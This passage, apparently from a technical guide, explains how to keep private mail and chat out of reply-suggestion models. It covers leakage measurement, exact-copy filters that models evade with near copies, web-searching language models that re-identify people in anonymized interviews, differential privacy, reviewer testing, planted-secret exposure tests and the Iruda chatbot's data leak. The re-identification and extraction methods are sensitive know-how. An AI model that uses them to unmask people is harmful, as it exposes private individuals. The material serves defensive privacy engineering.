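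This model could write only the 10,000 most frequent words in the corpus, so it had no way to produce a rare surname or an unusual door code. A larger model that builds words from pieces can spell anything. It correctly predicted 333,099 sequences unique to one user, but a public model that had never seen the posts predicted 115,920, about a third as many, so a correct prediction is not necessarily a leak. Inan and colleagues therefore compared how surprising each sequence was to the two models:

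leakage = log(perplexity under the public model / perplexity under the trained model)

A value near zero means that anyone could have guessed the sequence from general knowledge of English. The highest value for the larger model was 11.96, so the public model's perplexity on that sequence was thousands of times as high as the larger model's. Many of the sequences with high values contained personal information, and Inan and colleagues concluded that there is a strong need to scrub the text used to train models of this type. A small vocabulary is a useful extra protection, but it does not protect a private phrase made of ordinary words, such as "copper walnut Tuesday".

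Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, compared models trained with and without scrubbing. They extracted 23 percent of the personal information in the training text from an undefended model and 0 percent from a model trained on scrubbed text. But the tagger that scrubbed the text also decided what counted as personal information, so any name it missed during scrubbing would have been missing from the results too. The 0 percent therefore confirms only that a model does not repeat information that was removed from its training text.

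### Blocking exact copies

A developer who cannot find every secret in the training text can try to stop the model from copying any of that text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter to find out what it would miss, and described it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence of ten tokens that occurs in the training text. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model outputs a different one.

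The check has to be fast, so the program stores the ten-token runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. For an 800-gigabyte training collection, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only repeated runs and 40.5 gigabytes when it held all runs.

The filter prevented every exact copy of a listed run, but the models produced near copies instead. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code, but it still produced memorized code with changed capital letters and spaces. When Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as many memorized passages. They caution that their measure of similarity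 may count too many or too few. Even so, finding no exact copies in a model's output is weak evidence that the model has memorized nothing.

Such a filter suits replies even less well than program code. "The door code is 4471" is too short to contain a run of ten words, and few suggested replies reach 150 characters. Matching shorter runs would block sentences that a reply system should produce. Even at ten words, the filter would block "Let me know if you have any questions or concerns", which many people have written. The smaller table would be even less suitable, because it lists common runs and leaves out a secret that appears once. For replies, the table should contain runs that only a few users have written. It would then need as much protection as the corpus, because anyone who obtained it could test guesses at a door code against it.

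### Identifying the writer of an anonymized text

Until recently, identifying the author of an anonymized text took a skilled investigator hours, so few people had reason to fear it. Language models that search the web can now often do it cheaply. Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of their posts, and gave the summaries to such a model. It correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. In this and similar tests, each profile cost one to four dollars to process.

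People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so the figure would be lower for most anonymous accounts. The researchers also tested the model on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before release. They believe the model correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research.

Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in that collection, most of them with people in other occupations, and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4 percent. This rate is a better guide to an ordinary participant's risk. Because nobody could confirm the matches with certainty, they had a language model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They tried several ways of hiding the person's identity on a sample of 143 of these interviews, choosing only ones where at least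 one model had already identified the person.

Masking with Presidio changed 0.42 percent of the characters and lowered the average success rate of twelve model set-ups at identifying people only from 75.1 to 62.0 percent. For 85.3 percent of the transcripts, at least one model still found the right person. People were typically identifiable from a role together with a project and a time span, described in ordinary words that contain few names. Replacing such details with false ones changed 0.85 percent of the characters and lowered the average to 34.2 percent. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name.

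Instructing a model to protect privacy reduced the average further, to 21.6 percent, but several of the models are free to download, so an attacker can leave the instruction out. Blocking web search doesn't fully prevent identification either, because three of the downloadable models identified 15 to 28 percent of the 822 people without searching, using what they had learned in training.

Rewriting the whole text protects better than masking. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, again chosen because a model had already identified the speaker. The table gives the range of results across three attacking models and the share of the content useful for research that a reader could still recover.

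| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a fixed list of attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, list of attributes adapted to each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

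AURA, the researchers' own method, first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the particular speaker. It then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and masks the passages that changed. Finally, it generates several replacements for each passage and keeps the one that reveals least. Most of the privacy gain seems to come from the first step, since a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, left 3 to 14 speakers identifiable. The detailed instructions for a single rewrite probably did worse than the brief ones because they also told the model what to preserve.

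All of these attacks require the text itself, so a contractor or thief with a copy of the corpus can carry them out, but someone who sees only suggested replies cannot. A short message and its reply contain much less information than an interview with eight long answers. Whole threads contain more, so a corpus of separate pairs is safer than one of complete conversations. Rewriting every message would change how the replies sound, which is what the system is supposed to learn. Most developers would do better to cut threads short, restrict access, and rewrite only the text they intend to publish.

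### Comparing meanings instead of words

Developers often check scrubbed text by measuring how many words it shares with the original. Suppose a program changes "I start chemo on Monday" to "My cancer treatment begins after the weekend". The sentences have no words in common, so the text gets an excellent privacy score, even though it still reveals that the writer has cancer and when treatment starts.

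Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, compare meanings instead. They break each original record x into single claims and assume that an attacker knows three of them, in different words. A search program L uses these three claims, x̃, to find the best match in the sanitized collection D′. A language model then judges how far each claim in the original differs from what the matching record supports. The privacy score is the average of this difference μ over all records:

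privacy = average of μ(x, L(x̃, D′))

A low score proves that the sanitization failed. A high score proves less, because a better attack might find more.

After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool had removed personal information from a collection of medical notes, an attacker could still infer 74 percent of the original information. Artificial text from a model trained on the original notes still revealed 48 percent. The first figure overstates the tool's failure, because the notes came from questions in a medical licensing examination and were mostly symptoms and diagnoses, which a tool that removes names and addresses is supposed to leave in. But the method does measure a real risk to patients, since a colleague who knows that someone lost a job in March and swims every morning could find that person's record and read the rest of it.

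The same procedure works on a response corpus. Someone takes three facts from an original conversation, searches the scrubbed corpus for them, and reads what else the best match reveals. If it reveals the dentist's epilepsy, removing names did little to protect the dentist's privacy.

### Differentially private training

Unlike every filter discussed so far, differentially private training does not have to recognize the secret or a copy of it, because it limits how much any one contribution can change the model, whatever that contribution contains. The limit is the same factor e^ε used in the private selection of sentences for a response set, but here it applies to the trained model, and so to everything the model later generates, however many questions an attacker asks.

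In ordinary training, the program repeatedly takes a batch of examples and works out for each one how to adjust the model's parameters to predict it better. This adjustment is the gradient, g. Private training shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C, adds the gradients up, and then adds random noise whose width is σ times C. For a batch of B users, the model moves along

(1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise)

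Suppose C is 1 and the noise has a width of 5. Anna's passphrase is unlike anything else in the corpus, so it may produce a gradient of length 8. The program cuts this to 1, and the noise hides most of what is left. If 1,000 people in the batch share a habit, such as answering "Thanks" with "You're welcome", their gradients can add up to a length of 1,000 in the same direction, which is much larger than the noise.

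In the tests by Jayaraman and colleagues, private training with ε = 1 stopped almost all the leaks. The attacks found nothing except a single password in each of two cases, even when each secret appeared ten times. Perplexity on new text rose from 48.3 to 59.1, or from 43.4 when compared with the model whose training stopped early. Lukas and colleagues could extract 3 percent of the personal information after private training, down from 23 percent without it.

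Inan and colleagues measured the cost at several settings. These are the results for their small model, where a lower ε means stronger privacy.

| Setting | Sequences from a single user | Perplexity | Next word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 3,757 | 69.4 | 23.7% |
| ε = 26.4 | 30 | 96.5 | 21.5% |
| ε = 6.20 | 11 | 107.8 | 20.8% |
| ε = 4.68 | 5 | 130.3 | 19.6% |
| ε = 3.28 | 0 | 290.0 | 14.5% |

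The loosest setting, ε = 26.4, cut the number of sequences by more than 99 percent, even though its formal guarantee is practically meaningless (e^26.4 is about 290 billion). Limiting each user's influence evidently removes much of the memorization in practice. The strictest setting removed the last few sequences but made the model much worse at predicting text.

Differential privacy reduces a model's quality less when the model has already learned English from public text. When Inan and colleagues began with a model trained on news, they reached a perplexity of 106.7 at ε = 4.47, compared with 130.3 at the slightly looser setting in the table. Applying differential privacy to the text instead of the training does far more damage to usefulness. Random word replacement at ε = 10 protected all 53 interviewees but left nothing to study. Xin and colleagues had a privately trained model write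 artificial medical notes, which were less useful for answering the examination questions than no notes at all.

A developer also has to decide whose influence to limit. Jayaraman and colleagues protected each message–reply pair, while Inan and colleagues protected each user. If the guarantee covers single pairs and a password appears in ten of them, the ε for that password is ten times as large, so ε = 1 becomes ε = 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. The tests found no leak of that size, but the guarantee no longer rules one out. In a deliberately extreme test with ε = 100 and each password repeated up to 1,000 times, as many as 27 of the 100 passwords leaked. For mail, the guarantee should therefore cover everything one user wrote.

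Even then, as Lukas and colleagues point out, the guarantee fails for secrets that many people repeat. The private selection of sentences has the same weakness. If the 300 colleagues who wrote about Martin's heart attack are all in one batch, their gradients can add up to 300, while the noise has a width of only 5. The training program can't distinguish his illness from a common habit, such as answering "Thanks" with "You're welcome".

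Quoted replies create such repetition even when nobody gossips. If Anna sends a passphrase to 40 people and each reply quotes her message, the passphrase is in 41 people's mail, and the program counts it as written by 41 users. Deleting quoted text before training, as Google did for Smart Reply, prevents this. Private training protects a passphrase that scrubbing missed, but it would not remove Martin's name from all 300 messages, as scrubbing can. A generative model that learns from private mail therefore needs both, and it can still produce "I hope the plant manager's heart is better" if enough colleagues wrote it.

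## Human review and tests before release

Any reader can see that "I hope the plant manager's heart is better" is about somebody's illness, but no filter pattern flags it. Developers employ reviewers to catch such sentences, as well as replies that are curt, assume something about the recipient or imply an insult. But reviewers also miss things, disagree and get tired, so developers have to test them as well as the filters.

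### What reviewers see and what they look for

Reviewers should see only text that has already passed the automatic privacy checks. Microsoft trains and evaluates its reply model without letting employees read customers' messages. To measure quality, a program compares each suggestion with the reply the person actually sent. Developers use public and personal emails when they need to examine the model more closely.

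Reviewers don't see the messages that a sentence was originally written to answer, so they should invent some. For "Can't wait!", a reviewer would imagine messages about a concert, a deadline and a funeral.

Angela P. and Talia L. (2021), who worked as content designers at Facebook, describe in *Say anything?* how the company prepared suggested comments. Engineers extracted the most common comments in anonymous form and removed phrases such as "i hate u". The designers then deleted comments that broke the rules in a written playbook and grouped the rest by the type of post they suited. Language managers checked them for each country. The designers considered both the user and the recipient. Until the user taps a suggestion, it comes from the company, which seems to endorse it. Afterwards, the recipient can't tell it from something the user typed. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the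 company ought to suggest the comment and how it would feel to receive it.

This review sheet combines some of Facebook's rules with problems particular to mail. Apart from "woah!", the examples are invented.

| Question | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assume anyone's gender, age, family, health or religion? | "Enjoy it with your husband!" | Remove |
| Could it point to a particular person, place or event? | "See you at Lena's." | Remove |
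| Is it curt, hostile or too familiar? | "Whatever." | Remove |
| Is it misspelled, or slang that some people won't understand? | "woah!" | Remove |
| Does it promise or permit something the user may not intend? | "Approved, go ahead and pay." | Remove |
| Would it be cruel after some ordinary message? | "Can't wait!" | Keep, but test it with such messages |

Facebook's designers generally followed the rule "when in doubt, take it out". This rule suits a response set, but reviewers may have more doubts about replies that mention religion or a same-sex partner. Someone should therefore check which subjects recur in the sentences they remove.

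### What a sample can show

If a response set has 50,000 sentences and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, one full reading takes about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Ten seconds is at the fast end even for professional content moderators, who often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision, according to Spence and DeMarco (2025) in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At 30 seconds per sentence, the reading takes about 417 hours.

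A random sample of 3,000 sentences takes only a little over eight hours, but it shows much less. If a share p of the list is bad, the probability that n random sentences include no bad one is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

If about 0.1 percent of the list is bad, a random sample of 3,000 sentences has a 5 percent chance of containing no bad ones. A reviewer who finds nothing bad in the sample can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that less than about 0.1 percent of the list is bad, which could still mean about 50 sentences. To show with the same confidence that there are fewer than five, the reviewer would have to check about 22,500 sentences, nearly half the list, so it makes more sense to read all of it.

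The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad sentence in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to 0.125 percent, or about 62 sentences.

Popular and rare sentences need different samples. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 sentences make up 80 percent of what users see. A random sample of 3,000 from the list would include only about 30 of those 500. Sampling 3,000 suggestions from actual use would cover the popular sentences much better, but a sentence that appears once in a million suggestions would have only a 0.3 percent chance of being included. The developer should have several people read all 500 popular sentences, each with a range of messages. Pairing each sentence with 20 messages makes 10,000 pairs, which take about 28 hours to read. One careful reading of each of the other 49,500 sentences, without a message, may have to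 be enough.

To find a generative system's rare failures, testers have to send it the messages most likely to cause them, such as news of a death, an insult or a request for a password.

### Why two readers catch less than expected

If two readers each catch 90 percent of the bad sentences and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent, so together they catch 99 percent. But if both miss the same 10 percent, for example because those sentences use slang neither reader knows, together they still catch only 90 percent.

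Researchers who screen scientific papers for reviews have measured the benefit of a second reader. In a randomized trial described in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single readers missed about 13 percent of the relevant studies and pairs missed about 3 percent, which is close to what we would expect if the two readers' misses were independent. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier comparison in which single readers missed between 0 and 58 percent, with a median of 5 percent.

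A language model can serve as the second reader, and two models can replace both people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared which planted errors ten AI systems found in astrophysics papers. The average correlation between two systems was 0.39, where 0 means that their finds overlap no more than chance would explain. If two readers each miss a share m and their results have a correlation r, the share that both miss is

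m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of the text they should flag, and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both miss the same 4.5 percent. Together they catch 95.5 percent, instead of the 99 percent they would catch if their misses were independent. A second reviewer who knows the slang of a particular group may therefore add more than one who scores higher but is similar to the first.

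The overlap between two readers also gives an estimate of what both missed. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, start from a method that biologists use to count fish. If reader A finds a items, reader B finds b, and c of these are the same, then

items missed by both ≈ (a − c)(b − c) / c

If reader A finds 60 bad sentences and reader B finds 50, with 40 in common, they have found 70 between them and probably missed about five. Webster and Kemp's more exact formula gives six. Both formulas work only if all bad sentences are equally easy to find, so they fail when both readers tend to miss the same ones. If there are 100 bad sentences and both readers find the same 90 because neither knows the slang in the other ten, the simple formula gives zero missed.

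### Rare items, tired readers and distress

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. Majority voting increased the misses, and adding voters increased them further, because the typical voter was wrong. But if one objection is enough to flag an item, adding a reader can only raise recall.

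Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and a third of the images were test items, on which users got immediate feedback about whether they were right. When one in five test items also showed a cancerous cell, individual users missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells. When half of the test items did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

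A developer can likewise mix equal numbers of known good and bad sentences into each reviewer's work and show the right answer after each. The benefit may differ between sentences and cells, but a filtered response set probably has far fewer than one bad sentence in ten, so reviewers have even more reason to expect none. The developer can also use the known sentences to measure each reviewer's recall, and repeat some late in the day to check whether the reviewer has become tired and less consistent.

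Reading a response set after filtering is fairly mild work, but people who label abusive text for a classifier or read a blocklist's matches see much worse. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4 percent. Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, meaning trauma from exposure to other people's suffering, but not significantly less general distress. A single survey can't show what caused these differences, but the results support rotating the worst material so that nobody reads it every day.

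### When reviewers disagree

Careful reviewers still disagree about tone. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), an annotator who labelled 500 French comments twice gave the same answer 97 to 98 percent of the time, but marked nearly 10 percent as "maybe". A second annotator agreed with the first on about 90 percent. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators had three rounds of training but reached an agreement of only 0.56 on toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

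More training for reviewers will not remove all such disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts near the line between hateful and merely offensive. Annotators had labelled the posts and highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73.1 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, both annotators had highlighted largely the same words but judged them differently. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that people's beliefs and identities can affect what offends them. A team of similar reviewers may therefore agree because they all overlook the same offence.

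*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates several causes of differing judgments, and each needs a different response. Two people may always judge "You're being ridiculous." differently because one is stricter, so the developer has to decide which standard applies. "Oh, that's just perfect." may be sincere or sarcastic, so the same person may change their mind about it, and removing it is safest. A reviewer who regularly misses the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss." needs training, or a colleague to read the same sentences. A momentary slip disappears when the reviewer looks again. To tell these causes apart, reviewers should write a short reason for each decision and judge some sentences twice.

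Annotators sometimes give different answers that are compatible. When annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026) reviewed their differences, they often accepted both answers as correct. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question.

One reasoned objection should be enough to remove a sentence from a response set. The same rule makes sense for personal information. In *Comparing Rule-based, Feature-based and Deep Neural Methods for De-identification* (2020), two annotators labelled Dutch medical records, and text generally counted as personal even if only one of them had marked it. This rule matters most for details that identify someone indirectly. In *Beyond De-Identification* (2025), two annotators reached an agreement of 0.87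 on indirect identifiers in hospital records, but only 0.41 on the category "details". Human readers are therefore least reliable on some of the information that detectors also miss.

A labelled test set should keep both labels when annotators disagree about tone. The two students in the 2026 filter audit disagreed on 15 percent of sentences, and a single "correct" label for each would have hidden this. With both labels, developers can report a filter's results separately for agreed and disputed sentences, because failures on the agreed ones show a clear fault in the filter.

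### A test set that the list-makers have not seen

Before release, someone who did not write the lists should test the whole process on labelled text its developers have never seen. For Agent Assist, Google suggests training on three weeks of a month's conversations and testing on the fourth. A filter's developer should also remove test messages that nearly repeat earlier ones, because companies send the same notices every week. Once developers have read what the filter missed and added entries to catch it, the test set no longer gives a fair estimate of how well the filter works, and they need a new set for the next release.

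*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) shows how much test results depend on where the test text comes from. The team trained a model to remove personal information from one hospital's Dutch medical notes and tested it on 300 notes from that hospital, set aside before training. Two physicians labelled the 300 notes independently, then settled their differences to produce the answer key. The model caught 98.9 percent of the identifying characters, about the same as each physician alone, though the physicians were scored against a key they had helped to write. On 100 notes from a general practice, the model caught 87.0 percent. A second version, trained only on artificial notes, did worse at the hospital (96.1 percent) but better at the practice (90.3 percent). A developer who filters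 both office mail and chat therefore needs a test set from each.

The results should include recall for every category and language, but estimates based on few examples are uncertain. If a filter catches 45 of 50 Italian insults, its measured recall is 90 percent, but its true recall could be from about 78 to 97 percent. Even if a filter catches all 59 items in a test, that shows only that recall is above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testing ten categories in five languages to that standard would require 2,950 labelled items, 59 for each combination.

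A filter that removes everything has perfect recall, so the test set also needs harmless text that resembles the bad text. *Morpheus* (2026) reports such a test of a system for Greek medical notes. The system removed 96.59 percent of 7,937 identifiers and damaged 2.82 percent of 6,747 harmless items. The identifiers it missed included the complete phone numbers of two relatives. Someone should also read the misses, because a percentage doesn't show what they contain.

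Contrast pairs make this test stricter. Each pair has one item to block and one to allow, with as little difference between them as possible:

- "Nobody would miss you." and "Nobody would miss it."
- "Call me on 412-555-7310." and "Your order is 412-555-7310."
- "That's great news!" after a death and after a new contract.

A filter passes a pair only if it gets both items right, so a filter that blocks everything scores zero. Testers can also change one feature of a message at a time. When Hellemans and colleagues replaced the names in their test notes with other names, recall did not fall significantly. But when they changed how patients' names were written, the hospital-trained model lost up to 19.2 percentage points. It had evidently learned the hospital's way of writing names as well as what a name is.

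### Planting secrets

A labelled set tests what the filters remove, but developers of a generative model also need to know how much of the remaining text the model memorizes. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) plant invented secrets in the training text and measure how well the model has learned them. This method can reveal memorization before any secret appears in a suggestion, unlike the tests in which attackers coaxed planted passwords out of reply models.

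The tester chooses a template, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and draws the digits at random. The tester then inserts different numbers once, ten times, a hundred times and so on, and trains a test model exactly as the real one will be trained. Afterwards, the tester ranks all possible numbers by how likely the model finds each sentence. A planted number at the top of this ranking has rank 1. If R is the set of possible values, then

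exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

There are 10⁹ numbers of nine digits, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. A number the model has not memorized typically ranks near the middle and has an exposure of about 1. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on text containing 281265017 ranked that number first out of a billion.

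Scoring every possible value takes too long for large sets, but the tester can score a random sample and use the share that the model finds at least as likely as the secret:

exposure ≈ −log₂(share)

If one in 1,024 random phrases is at least as likely as the secret, the exposure is 10. When a secret is so well memorized that no phrase in the sample is nearly as likely, Carlini and colleagues estimate its exposure by fitting a curve to the sample's scores and extrapolating.

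Carlini and colleagues used the method on Smart Compose, which Google trained on the mail of millions of users. They planted phrases of five or seven random words and treated the middle one or three words as unknown. When a phrase was very rare, they found no sign that the model had memorized it. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, meaning that access to the model made guessing about 1,000 times easier, which they found was far from enough to extract the phrase.

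However, an exposure of 10 can be harmful when there are few possible secrets. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possibilities, and an exposure of 10 narrows them to about ten guesses. Three unknown words from a 20,000-word vocabulary have 8 trillion possible combinations, so the same exposure still leaves about 8 billion guesses. The template should therefore resemble the secrets that people really send.

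The test also helps developers choose between training methods. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to almost the same accuracy. One memorized its planted phrase so strongly that they could extract it after nine insertions, while the other memorized much less. In their experiments, stopping training early did not prevent memorization, but differentially private training did, with some loss of accuracy.

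A reply system is worth testing with two groups of secrets, one planted before scrubbing and one after. The first group tests the whole process, and the second shows what the model would do with a secret that the scrubber missed.

### Setting the required recall

No detector finds everything, so the developer has to decide in advance how much it may miss. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) works out this limit from an accepted level of risk. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has to share anonymized search data with competing search engines. Detectors look for names, phone numbers and similar items in each query. Alphabet must withhold the query if any item they find is not on a list of terms that more than 50 signed-in users have searched for.

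Let V be the share of people whom someone with the data could identify. d'Entremont and colleagues assume a 30 percent chance that a recipient tries to identify people and a 12.6 percent chance of a data breach. They accept a total risk of 5 percent, the strictest of the usual limits for data that is not public:

1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.05

The largest V that satisfies this is 0.1186. If each query contains one identifier and a missed identifier is enough to identify someone, the detector may miss 11.86 percent of identifiers, so it needs a recall of at least 88 percent. The low attack probabilities depend on contracts, audits and restricted access. Without these protections, V itself may be at most 0.05, and the required recall rises to 95 percent.

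They also suggest a stricter recall of 97.6 percent, which allows for errors in the data and for matches that nobody can verify. They divide the accepted risk by about five because only about a fifth of possible matches would be both correct and verifiable. This adjustment makes sense for judging an attack that counts only verified matches. But errors and failed checks make a leaked name less useful to an attacker, so it is hard to see why a detector would need higher recall because of them.

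The researchers tried such an attack themselves. They looked for 98,501 real people in the search data, and Alphabet, which paid for the study, confirmed 93 matches. Each match took about three hours of work. The match rate was 0.094 percent, below the researchers' limit of 0.47 percent. But they didn't measure the detectors' recall or attack the names that the detectors had missed, so the result does not show that the detectors were good enough.

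For a public reply feature, 95 percent recall is a better starting point than 88 percent, because the developer can't audit everyone who uses the feature. Even 95 percent is too low for people whose names appear repeatedly. A detector with recall r and independent misses catches all of k mentions with probability rᵏ. To have a 95 percent chance of removing all ten mentions of one person, it needs a recall of about 99.5 percent.

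A percentage also conceals how many people it affects. Suppose a corpus contains N pieces of personal information, a model would reveal a share q of those that the scrubber misses, and the developer accepts A revealed items. Then

required recall = 1 − A / (N × q)

If there are 200,000 phone numbers, the developer accepts ten leaks, and the model would reveal one in a thousand of the numbers the filter misses (q), the filter needs 95 percent recall. If the model would reveal one in ten, the required recall rises to 99.95 percent, which is more than Hellemans and colleagues' model achieved even on notes from its own hospital. The developer then has to reduce q, through private training or a fixed response set, rather than rely on finding a better detector. Planted secrets give a rough estimate of q.

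### After release

With a fixed response set, the program can log how responses are used without storing anyone's messages. It should count how often users see, tap, edit and report each response, and record the versions of the list and the model. An automatic label such as "bad news" can show what sort of message the response answered. Generated suggestions are harder to log because their text may contain private details. It is safer to record only which filter acted on a suggestion, and to keep the text only if the user attaches it to a report.

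The rate of user reports is more informative than the number. Suppose users report an average of two suggestions per million they see. Ten reports about "Got it." after 5 million displays would match that average. Two reports about a sentence that users have seen 2,000 times would be 500 times the average rate, so the developer should suspend the sentence until someone has read it. A low rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because many people who dislike a suggestion never report it, so someone should keep reading random samples.

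The developer should remove a sentence containing personal information or a slur as soon as one report of it is confirmed. If a sentence is unsuitable only as a reply to certain messages, the developer can keep it and stop the program from offering it in response to them. Facebook's team similarly adjusted its model when many users reported that a comment didn't suit a post. The team also followed the news and employees' feedback, because an emoji can become a controversial symbol while the list stays the same. After a disaster, a developer may have to temporarily suspend cheerful replies in the affected region.

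A developer can quickly withdraw a sentence from a fixed list, but should also look for variants of it and record why it was withdrawn. The next version of the list will come from much the same mail, where the sentence is still common, so the program needs a permanent list of withdrawn sentences to keep them from being added again.

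## A response database that leaked: the Iruda chatbot

A developer can quickly withdraw a bad sentence only if the list is short enough for someone to know its contents. The Korean company Scatter Lab gave its chatbot Iruda (Lee Luda in some English reports) a list of about 100 million sentences from private chats. Iruda played a 20-year-old student and talked with people on Facebook Messenger. It opened on 23 December 2020, and by early January it had more than 320,000 users, 85 percent of them teenagers, as Choi reports in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*. On 11 January Scatter Lab announced that it was suspending the service, after users had published replies that insulted minorities and others that appeared to contain strangers' names, addresses and bank account numbers.

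### From a dating app to a chatbot

The sentences came from two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. People who wanted dating advice gave Science of Love their chats from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and it estimated how much affection the chats showed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 users. The chats also included messages from the people those users were talking to. Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Scatter Lab did not get those people's consent.

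Iruda chose each reply from a response database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The main advantage of a fixed list is that people can normally read it in advance, but at ten seconds a sentence, reading Scatter Lab's list once would take about 278,000 hours, or some 140 years of full-time work. The design was also bad for privacy because Iruda answered with sentences that real women had written to people they knew, whereas a generative model repeats private text only if it has memorized it.

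### What the company said it had removed

In its statement of 11 January, Scatter Lab said it had removed names, nicknames, email addresses, all digits and all English text from the data, according to Buaeri in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Four days later, Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company said the database consisted of separate, independent sentences and contained nothing that identified a person.

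Deleting every digit removes phone numbers and account numbers written in digits, whatever their format. It also removes harmless numbers, but a chatbot for small talk can do without most of them. The rule is much less effective for addresses, because Koreans write the names of people and places in Korean script. A message saying "Jihoon moved to 27 Yeonnam-dong" would lose only the 27. Numbers written out as words would also remain.

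Everything else then depends on detecting names, which is difficult in Korean chat. The script has no capital letters, friends usually leave out the surname, and a speaker addressing Jihoon may add an ending to his name. Some given names are also ordinary words, such as Haneul, which means "sky".

Splitting the chats into single sentences offered some protection because it separated facts that might identify a person in combination, but one sentence can contain enough to identify someone. The company also argued that nothing could leak because its AI stored data as vectors. That may be true of the ranking model, but the database had to store the sentences as readable text for Iruda to send them.

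The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, found instead that Scatter Lab had trained the model without taking any steps to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages.

The two accounts may be about different text. The commission's finding concerns the messages that trained the model, while some of the company's statements concern the database of replies. If Scatter Lab scrubbed only the database, the digits would have been missing from Iruda's replies but present in the training text. That would still contradict the company's statement, which Choi reported on 10 January, that it had de-identified all the data used for training.

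Kim and Choi both report that bank account numbers leaked, which should have been impossible in ordinary digits if the company had deleted every digit from the database. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said in an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or "mosaics". That count comes from an interested party, and the commission's findings on the training text do not establish which screenshots were genuine, so how much Iruda itself leaked remains uncertain.

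### The names on GitHub

The best documented leak came from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, rather than from the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had AI models there, together with a sample of real conversations. The commission counted 1,431 sentences in the sample. They contained 22 given names and 34 names of districts and neighbourhoods, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

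In materials that accompanied its apology of 13 January, which Cho covers in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, Scatter Lab admitted that software had removed real names automatically but had missed some. It described the sample as 100 conversations with about 1,700 sentences.

The commission's figures work out to one remaining name per 65 sentences. At that rate, a database of 100 million sentences would contain about 1.5 million names. This estimate is rough at best, since Scatter Lab may have used a better filter on the database, and nobody knows whether the sample was typical. The figures show that the company's automatic name removal could leave many names behind, but they don't give the filter's recall.

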